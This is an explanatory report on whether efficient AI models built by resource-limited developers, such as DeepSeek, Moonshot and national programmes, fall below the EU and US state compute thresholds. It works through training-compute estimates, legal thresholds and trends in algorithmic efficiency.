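# Can efficient AI models from low-resource settings escape compute thresholds?

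## What compute thresholds are, and why cheap models might escape them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places extra duties on the developer of an AI model. Developers of models below it have lighter duties or none. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted such thresholds. The models most likely to cause large-scale harm have so far been the ones that took the most computation to train, so regulators can start looking for them by measuring training computation.

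Compute thresholds depend on a link between computation and ability, and that link isn't fixed. Engineers keep finding ways to get more out of each unit of computation, and developers short of chips, money, electricity or data have the strongest reason to look for them. If one of these developers built a model as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind, with a tenth or a hundredth of the computation, the heaviest rules would not apply to it. The model might then spread to Europe and the United States, as products designed for poorer markets sometimes do.

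### Counting the arithmetic

A neural network contains adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network text in small pieces, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Each multiplication or addition this requires is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

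FLOP are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the figure that chip makers advertise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to its speed. An old chip can perform as many FLOP as a new one if it runs for longer, so a law can set a threshold in FLOP without naming any hardware.

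For language models, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 comes from what happens to each parameter for each token: about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from roughly 300 billion tokens. So

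6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

which agrees with the figure of about 3 × 10^23 that Pistillo and colleagues give for it. For a mixture of experts, a design in which only a fraction of the parameters works on each token, P is that active fraction and not the full size of the model.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. With the same 15 trillion tokens, a model needs about 110 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 1.1 trillion to reach 10^26.

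### Why more compute has usually meant more ability

Since about 2020, researchers have measured how a language model's prediction error falls as its training grows. They found a smooth curve that holds over many orders of magnitude, and they call such regularities scaling laws. In simplified form:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L is the average error in predicting the next token, L₀ is the part of that error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error above L₀ by the same fraction. Progress by this route is therefore predictable, but each further cut by that fraction takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

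Lawmakers worry about what models can do rather than their prediction error, but abilities such as writing working software have tended to improve as the error falls, if less evenly. Pistillo and colleagues describe a general correspondence between compute and performance, with occasional surprising leaps. Developers have behaved as if they believed that more compute improves performance. Research cited in the same article estimates that the training compute of notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024, a pace at which a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half.

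The constants in the formula depend on how a model is trained, though. Cleaner data or a better design changes them, so that the same C gives a lower error. Because a threshold is set at a fixed C, a cheap model trained with better methods might reach the error of a larger one while staying below the threshold.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes a more radical criticism, arguing that training compute does not determine ability at the frontier. Developers now get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, or by building it into software that gives it tools and a memory. They can also fit abilities that once needed a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. These developments are real, but they support a weaker claim. A model that works on a problem for an hour still starts from what it learned in training, and high training compute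 remains a good sign that a model is worth examining. Ansari himself keeps thresholds as a first screen. But a count below the threshold no longer gives much assurance that a model lacks the abilities in question.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators could instead test each model for dangerous abilities and regulate those that have them, but this requires a model that already exists and tests that both the developer and the regulator trust. Compute is easier to use because developers choose the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so they can do the calculation above before training starts. The EU's procedure relies on this. According to the European Commission, a provider must give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher EU threshold, even if training is still under way. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute is essential to training, objective,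 and verifiable afterwards.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a further, practical reason for using training compute. It combines model size and the amount of data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The law therefore needs one threshold instead of two. The guidelines call compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and the Commission keeps open the option of replacing it.

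A high compute threshold also exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers almost automatically, because training at the frontier costs so much. Lawmakers wanted this exemption. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) describe tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A statement in the legislature's analysis of the bill describes its targets as companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The European Commission reasoned similarly about its lower threshold. It raised the threshold after a public consultation because its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits that had trained them purely for research.

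The exemption for small developers is deliberate. It rests on an inference that looked safe at the time, that a developer who can't afford the compute can't build a dangerous model either. If training becomes cheap enough, that inference fails, and the exemption that made the threshold fair to small developers also lets dangerous models escape it. In another finding in its act, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Pistillo and colleagues, who favour thresholds, likewise treat them as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and want a mechanism for updating them.

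### The lines in the law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with the same threshold, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, a narrower law focused on transparency.

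The lower of the EU's two thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act itself. It helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission chose the figure as typical of the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data (about 17 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb). The threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can count even if it was trained with less than 10^23.

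The AI Act sets the higher European threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has abilities on a par with the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider may contest this by arguing that the model lacks such abilities, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 operations and add a revenue test. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and has a basic set of duties. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more. New York's rules are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act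 before it took effect. Illinois' rules are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). As of late 2026, California's law is in force, but New York's and Illinois' have not yet taken effect.

| Line | Further test | What crossing it brings | Start | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | The model generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text | Duties for general-purpose models: technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
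| EU, 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | None | In addition: notice to the Commission, model evaluations, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| California, SB 53, 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | All: a short transparency report for each new model, reports of critical safety incidents. Large: a published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | 1 January 2026 | California Legislature |
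| New York, RAISE Act, 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Much as in California; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of administration | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315, 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Much as in New York; large developers also need a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

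The American threshold is ten times the EU's higher one. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore subject to the heaviest EU duties but to none of the duties in the three state laws.

For developers with little money, the revenue test matters more than the compute threshold. In all three states, a start-up with $20 million in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have to provide a transparency report, covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. It would not need to provide a safety framework or summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. In New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers. A small laboratory that belongs to a rich group does not get these exemptions, because its affiliates' revenue counts towards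 the test.

Earlier state legislation measured wealth by spending instead of revenue. The 2024 California bill that Newsom vetoed required a compute cost above $100 million in addition to the 10^26 operations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a test in New York's original act of more than $5 million spent on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, which the amendment replaced with a revenue test. As MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* explains, the earlier New York bill also treated some smaller models as frontier models if their developers had made them by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The amended definition has no such clause. Distillation is one of the main ways to make a capable model cheaply, so dropping the clause probably matters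 more for whether cheap models escape the thresholds than the switch to revenue does.

The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk. A provider with no income must meet the full set of duties if its model crosses 10^25 FLOP, even if it publishes the model under an open-source licence. Developers of cheap models therefore have the most to gain from a low compute count in Europe. In the American states, a poor developer escapes the heavier duties on either compute or revenue, so lowering the compute threshold would not bring it under them.

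### The argument in four premises

The claim that efficient models from low-resource settings can escape compute thresholds is really four claims joined together:

1. Developers with few resources can build models with the abilities the threshold was meant to catch.
2. The compute the law counts for these models lies below the line.
3. The models come into use in regulated markets.
4. Once there, no other rule puts equivalent duties on them.

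If all four hold for the same model, a model with the abilities that worried lawmakers can be widely used in Europe or the United States without the safeguards they intended for it. Finding one model that is powerful, another that is cheap and a third that is popular in Europe would not show this.

Whether the first premise is true depends on which law applies, because the laws cover different abilities. Under the EU's standard, a model poses systemic risk if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so a frugal model that has only caught up with the frontier of two years ago does not qualify. The American state laws define "catastrophic risk" by the harm a model could materially contribute to, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model could do this by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, for example, or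 by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Such abilities stay just as dangerous when better models appear, so a frugal model could meet the American definition without meeting the EU's. "Few resources" is also ambiguous, since a laboratory can lack the best chips and still have a wealthy parent company.

The second premise is in tension with the first, because more ability has usually taken more compute. A developer who reaches dangerous abilities by training for longer also moves closer to the threshold, so both premises can hold only if greater efficiency offsets the need for more compute. Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the compute counted under the law, which may be more than the developer advertises. The EU, for instance, includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

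The argument also requires European or American users to adopt the model, whether through a company's online service, inside another firm's product, or as a free download. A model that serves farmers or clinics only in the country where it was built may cause serious problems there, but it leaves no gap in European or American protection.

The fourth premise depends on what "equivalent" means. European rules require developers of general-purpose models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data, but neither replaces testing whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the full duties then apply. On paper, that power closes the gap in Europe for any model the Commission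 notices and chooses to designate.

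## Who builds models with few resources, and how much compute the models take

People call AI developers "low-resource" for different reasons. A Chinese laboratory with billions of dollars in funding may be unable to buy the best chips. A national programme may have good chips but only a few hundred of them. A team making speech software for a small rural community may have one computer and hardly any recordings of the language. These developers conserve different resources, and only some of their methods reduce the training compute that regulators compare with a threshold.

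### Three kinds of developer

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China. The best-known laboratories working under these controls are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. In *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*, Tom's Hardware infers from Moonshot's disclosures about K3, its flagship model of July 2026, that Moonshot relies on export-grade Nvidia chips and a second, unnamed supplier.

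National and regional programmes work at a limited scale, with a fixed allotment of chips and time. They usually aim to give a country or region its own model that works well in its languages. South Korea's government funds a "Sovereign AI foundation model" project, Swiss universities built a model called Apertus, and Singapore has SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. In 2025, India's government chose Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, to build a national model.

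Frugal AI means systems designed from the start to work with little compute, data, power and money, often on cheap devices. Examples include the speech system for the Soliga, an Indigenous people of southern India, and the small language models of Lelapa AI, a South African company.

Whether DeepSeek counts as a low-resource developer is disputed. The case for calling it one rests on a comparison with its American rivals. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, whose author has visited Chinese laboratories, reports that they all have far less compute than their American counterparts. When he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class machines, Moonshot's researchers were shocked. Scarcity also seems to have shaped DeepSeek's engineering. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites technical commentary that attributes the low cost of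 R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, to its architecture, its training method, and ingenuity under export controls.

The argument against counting these companies as low-resource is that they aren't poor by any ordinary standard and have almost nothing in common with a clinic in Karnataka. The hedge fund High-Flyer backs DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), which would cost about $36 million to rent for a year at $2 per chip-hour. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent.

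Both sides have a point, because one is talking about chips and the other about money. A laboratory with few chips but plenty of money and talent can plausibly build a model near the frontier, as the argument's first premise requires. But it is much less like the small developers that lawmakers meant to spare.

### Counting DeepSeek-V3

V3 is a good place to start because DeepSeek published nearly everything needed for the sum. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on any one token, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb:

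6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Anyone who uses the total parameter count instead gets

6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 18 times as much and six times the threshold. An inactive parameter takes part in neither the prediction nor the adjustment for that token, so it costs no arithmetic.

The hardware rules out the larger figure of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for the main training run, or 9.6 × 10^9 GPU-seconds. At 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the H800's peak at 9.89 × 10^14 for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips ran at about 35% of peak, which is believable. The larger figure would require 6.2 × 10^15 operations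 per second from each chip, about three times its theoretical peak even with the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a more detailed formula to V3 and gets 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all stages. It concludes that DeepSeek's design does not evade the known scaling laws. The gap between 2.9 and 3.3 shows how far two reasonable estimates of the same run can differ.

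### How laboratories short of chips save

Mixture of experts lowers the compute count the most. In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every layer contains a large block of parameters that processes every token. A mixture of experts splits that block into many smaller ones, called experts. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 384 experts plus one shared expert that processes every token. In most layers, a small component called a router scores the 384 experts for each token. The model then runs the six with the highest scores, together with the shared expert, and adds up their outputs. The other 378 do no computation for that token.

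Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others mostly unused. In V3, DeepSeek added an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but not memory use. Between them, the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters, and tokens must be sent between chips to reach their experts. For V3, this communication took about as much time as the computation, which is a serious problem on chips with slow links. DeepSeek's engineers therefore wrote a schedule that lets the chips compute on one batch of text while they exchange data for another, and they limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

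Low-precision arithmetic reduces the time each calculation takes. Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in 16 or 32 bits. For most of the heavy multiplications in V3, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so a single unusually large number can ruin the accuracy of all the numbers scaled with it. DeepSeek limited the loss of accuracy in three ways. It gave each small group of numbers, such as 128 values, its own scaling factor. It moved running totals into 32-bit arithmetic at short intervals so that rounding errors didn't pile up. And it kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

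Low precision and better scheduling can make training faster and much cheaper, but they don't reduce the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), so they don't help keep a model under a compute threshold. A multiplication counts as one operation whether the numbers have 8 bits or 16, and whether or not the chip would otherwise have been waiting for data. DeepSeek also saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them later, which slightly raises the count. Cheaper training makes it easier to afford a run that crosses the threshold.

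Curating data can let a developer reach the same ability with fewer tokens, but DeepSeek used the gain to make V4 a better model. It filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk or from templates, because training on such text can degrade a model. It kept mathematics and code at the core of the collection and sought out long documents such as scientific papers. V4's training set has more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as V3's.

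### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's widely repeated claim that V3 cost about $5.6 million to train comes from the company's own report. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives $5.576 million. The hours break down as follows.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
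| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is plausible as a price for the computation. Epoch AI's method for converting FLOP into dollars assumes that chips in such a run achieve 15% to 35% of their peak performance and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. For V3, which used 8-bit arithmetic, the method gives roughly $2 million to $9 million.

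Much of the misunderstanding came from treating the price of one training run as the price of creating the model. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and the test runs it used to choose its architecture, algorithms and data. Because the total is hours multiplied by a rental price, it also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting the data. The last stage used distillation from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the breakdown doesn't list the cost of training that model. These omissions are probably large. According to Epoch AI's analysis, final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on compute for research and development.

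The omissions matter for the inference lawmakers drew from the cost, because a newcomer with only $5.6 million could not have made V3. It would first have had to pay for the research DeepSeek used to choose its training run. A newcomer would have an easier time today because DeepSeek has published its training method and the model's finished parameters. No threshold now in law depends on the cost of a training run, so the $5.6 million figure has no direct legal effect.

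### How close the newest models come to 10^25

DeepSeek's V4 generation has two models. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and learned from 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than V3. V4-Pro is another matter. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

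That is 3% below the European threshold. Training on one trillion more tokens would have brought the estimate almost exactly to 10^25. There is no evidence that DeepSeek was trying to stay just under the threshold. The margin is also far too small to rely on, because two sound estimates for V3 differed by about 12%, and the rule of thumb omits some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text, which matters for a model that reads up to a million tokens at once.

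The sum also covers only the main training run. Afterwards DeepSeek trained specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined them into one. It trained the specialists by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good attempts. DeepSeek doesn't give the compute for this stage in the main account of its training, but a comparable case suggests the scale. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the Chinese laboratory MiniMax ran 512 H800s for three weeks on reinforcement learning for its M1 model. At the 5% to 20% of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for such training, that is between 0.5 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. V4-Pro's margin is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a few specialists trained on the scale of M1 could use it up if the EU counts them.

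Moonshot has moved faster than DeepSeek. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. That gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, close to V3. K3, a year later, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reads 104 billion active parameters from its published configuration, more than three times K2's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's announcement, gives no token count, so any total is an estimate. The break-even point is easy to find, though:

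10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

K3 crosses the European threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. With 15.5 trillion, the number used for K2, it would fall just short, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With as many tokens as V4-Pro, it would reach 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers have generally used more data with each generation, so K3 is probably above the threshold.

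K3 is also a poor example of a cheap model. Fortune lists its price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $50. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 AI chips.

Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) reports a model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. The company said at release that it had trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 42 trillion tokens, so GLM-5 falls below that level even if the reported token count is somewhat too low. It is harder to tell whether later releases such as GLM-5.2 do too, because if Z.ai made them by training GLM-5 further, the additional compute adds to GLM-5's total.

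### Public programmes on a fixed budget

A public programme that trains from scratch tends to choose a model to fit the chips it has, as SK Telecom did with its A.X series, part of the Korean project. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team, with about four months for the whole project, estimated the FLOP available to it and then chose between a larger model and more training tokens. The resulting model has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the compute budget for the successor as about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. The team used it to train a model with 688 billion parameters, again with 33 billion active.

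That budget is enough to estimate the training compute without a token count. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so 512 of them could perform at most 7 × 10^24 in 70 days. At 15% to 35% of peak, the total is 1.0 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and 8-bit arithmetic might double it. A cluster a quarter the size of DeepSeek's, with newer chips, can therefore train a model with roughly as much compute as V3.

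Apertus, a Swiss public project, is a dense model with 70 billion parameters rather than a mixture of experts. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training uses all the parameters on every token, so it took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice as much as V3, though Apertus is about a tenth of the size. The run used 4,096 GPUs and about 6 million GPU-hours, more than double DeepSeek's. By this measure, the Swiss project had more resources for its training run than DeepSeek, whose efficiency alarmed the American industry.

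Programmes with less money start from someone else's model. SEA-LION's developers took Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and continued its training on 200 billion tokens chosen for Southeast Asia. This added 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the EU's lower threshold. They did the same with Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma on only eight H100s, which added 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. But Meta had already trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took 75 times as much compute as SEA-LION's developers added to it. Whether SEA-LION counts as a small model or a large one depends on whether the law adds the original training compute to the later training compute.

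In 2024 Sarvam released Sarvam-1, a 2-billion-parameter model for ten Indian languages and English, which it trained from scratch. A model of that size would need more than 8 trillion tokens to reach even 10^23 FLOP. A year later Sarvam built Sarvam-M on a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, so most of the computation behind it took place before Sarvam began.

### Frugal AI on cheap devices

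The language of the Soliga, who live in and around the forested hills of Karnataka, has too few written texts and recordings to train a large model from scratch. Developers usually build speech systems for such languages by taking a model already trained on many other languages and training it further on the new one.

Adapters make this affordable. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones alongside them. In the common version, each large table of parameters W, with d rows and d columns, gets a correction that is the product of two thin tables:

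W′ = W + B × A

Table B has d rows and r columns, and table A has r rows and d columns, where r is small. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, the full table has about 16.8 million parameters, while the correction, made from A and B, has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The computer has to store training information only for the correction, so a single modest GPU may be enough.

Freezing the model reduces the arithmetic less than these numbers imply. Each token still passes through the whole frozen model, and the training program still traces errors back through it. The program skips only calculating changes to the frozen parameters, which leaves about four operations per parameter and token instead of six. The total is tiny mainly because there is so little data. Training a speech model with a billion parameters on 100 hours of recordings, cut into 50 slices per second, for ten passes would take about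 10^18 FLOP even at the full six operations. That is a hundred-thousandth of the EU's lower threshold.

Compression helps a finished model fit on the device that runs it. A developer can round each parameter from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the memory to a quarter, or remove parameters that contribute little. Lelapa's 2024 model InkubaLM covers five African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiZulu, with 0.4 billion parameters. These take up 0.8 gigabytes at 16 bits and 0.2 gigabytes at 4, small enough for an inexpensive phone. K3, by contrast, needs about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Rounding a model after training doesn't change how much compute was used to train it, so a small file doesn't prove that training took little compute.

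Lelapa trained InkubaLM on 2.4 billion tokens, which makes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. It would take some 17,000 such runs to reach 10^23.

### The models on one scale

The table lists the models from least to most training compute and includes Grok-3, from the American company xAI, for comparison. Unless otherwise noted, the figures cover only the main training run.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Position |
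|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM (Lelapa) | 0.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 6 × 10^18 | under 0.001% | Below 10^23 |
| SEA-LION 9B | 9 billion | 200 billion added | 1.1 × 10^22, without the base model | 0.1% | Below 10^23 |
| SEA-LION 70B | 70 billion | 200 billion added | 8.4 × 10^22, without the base model | 0.8% | Below 10^23 |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | – | 1 to 5 × 10^24 (estimate from chip time) | 10–50% | 10^23 to 10^25 |
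| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 10^23 to 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 10^23 to 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 10^23 to 10^25 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 10^23 to 10^25 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 (estimate) | 68% | 10^23 to 10^25 |
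| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | At the edge of 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5 to 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | 97–210% | Probably above 10^25 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | – | – | over 10^26 (Epoch AI's estimate) | over 1,000% | Above 10^26 |

In Europe, the second premise was clearly true of the models that made Chinese laboratories famous for efficiency, but it is becoming doubtful for their successors. The training compute of DeepSeek's largest model tripled between V3 and V4-Pro. Moonshot's roughly tripled between K2 and K3, even assuming K3 used no more data than K2. Both companies have used their efficiency gains to build stronger models, which has brought them closer to the EU's compute threshold. The developers still well below it are those that train small models with little compute, and nobody has suggested that a 0.4-billion-parameter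 model for Hausa and Swahili has the abilities that the systemic-risk rules address.

The American threshold of 10^26 is much further off. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro used. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 passed the threshold in February 2025, and on current trends it expects around 30 notable models to be above it by the start of 2027. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a fifth or less of the compute of the largest American training runs, stay outside all three state laws on compute alone, and still be well above the European threshold.

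## How the compute needed for a given ability falls over time

Models trained with less compute eventually match the abilities of older models trained with more. The first premise, about what developers with few resources can build, depends on how long this takes and on whether the abilities are still dangerous by then.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes it from the price of hardware. Better algorithms help a model stay below a compute threshold because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach that ability, whereas better chips only lower the price of each operation.

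Falling prices exaggerate how quickly a given ability can be reached below a compute threshold, because they also reflect cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, which accounts for a factor of four. That leaves a roughly 50-fold fall, or 2.7-fold a year, attributable to better methods.

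Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency directly by fixing a result and looking for the least compute that achieves it each year. Work cited by Pilz and colleagues found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 97.7% less compute by 2019, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. A later analysis, which ran to 2022, found that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year.

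Estimates for language models are higher and much further apart. The lower ones are about threefold a year and others about sixfold. Estimates of how fast the compute falls for an ability that some model has already reached run from 16-fold to 60-fold. If an ability needs C₀ today and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t,

and a tenfold fall takes log 10 ÷ log g years. For an ability that needs 10^25 FLOP today, the estimates give:

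| Yearly fall | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The last row is hard to believe as a lasting trend. It implies that two years after a 10^25 run, a developer could get the same ability with a quarter of the compute that SEA-LION's team used to further train Google's small Gemma model on eight chips.

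### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a frontier model with a later one that catches up using less compute. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch lists training compute for some of the models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148.2 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh as much. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 170-fold in a year.

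But two weeks before GPT-5 appeared, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scores 145.8 and was trained with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so most of the difference in compute already existed when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI presumably didn't look for the smallest run that would reach 150 points, and Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Later developers also have advantages that have little to do with better algorithms: they know the ability is attainable, they can copy published methods, and they may be able to train on the stronger model's outputs. Because a catch-up rate includes all of this, it is suitable for predicting when somebody will reproduce an ability below a threshold, but not how fast the frontier will move.

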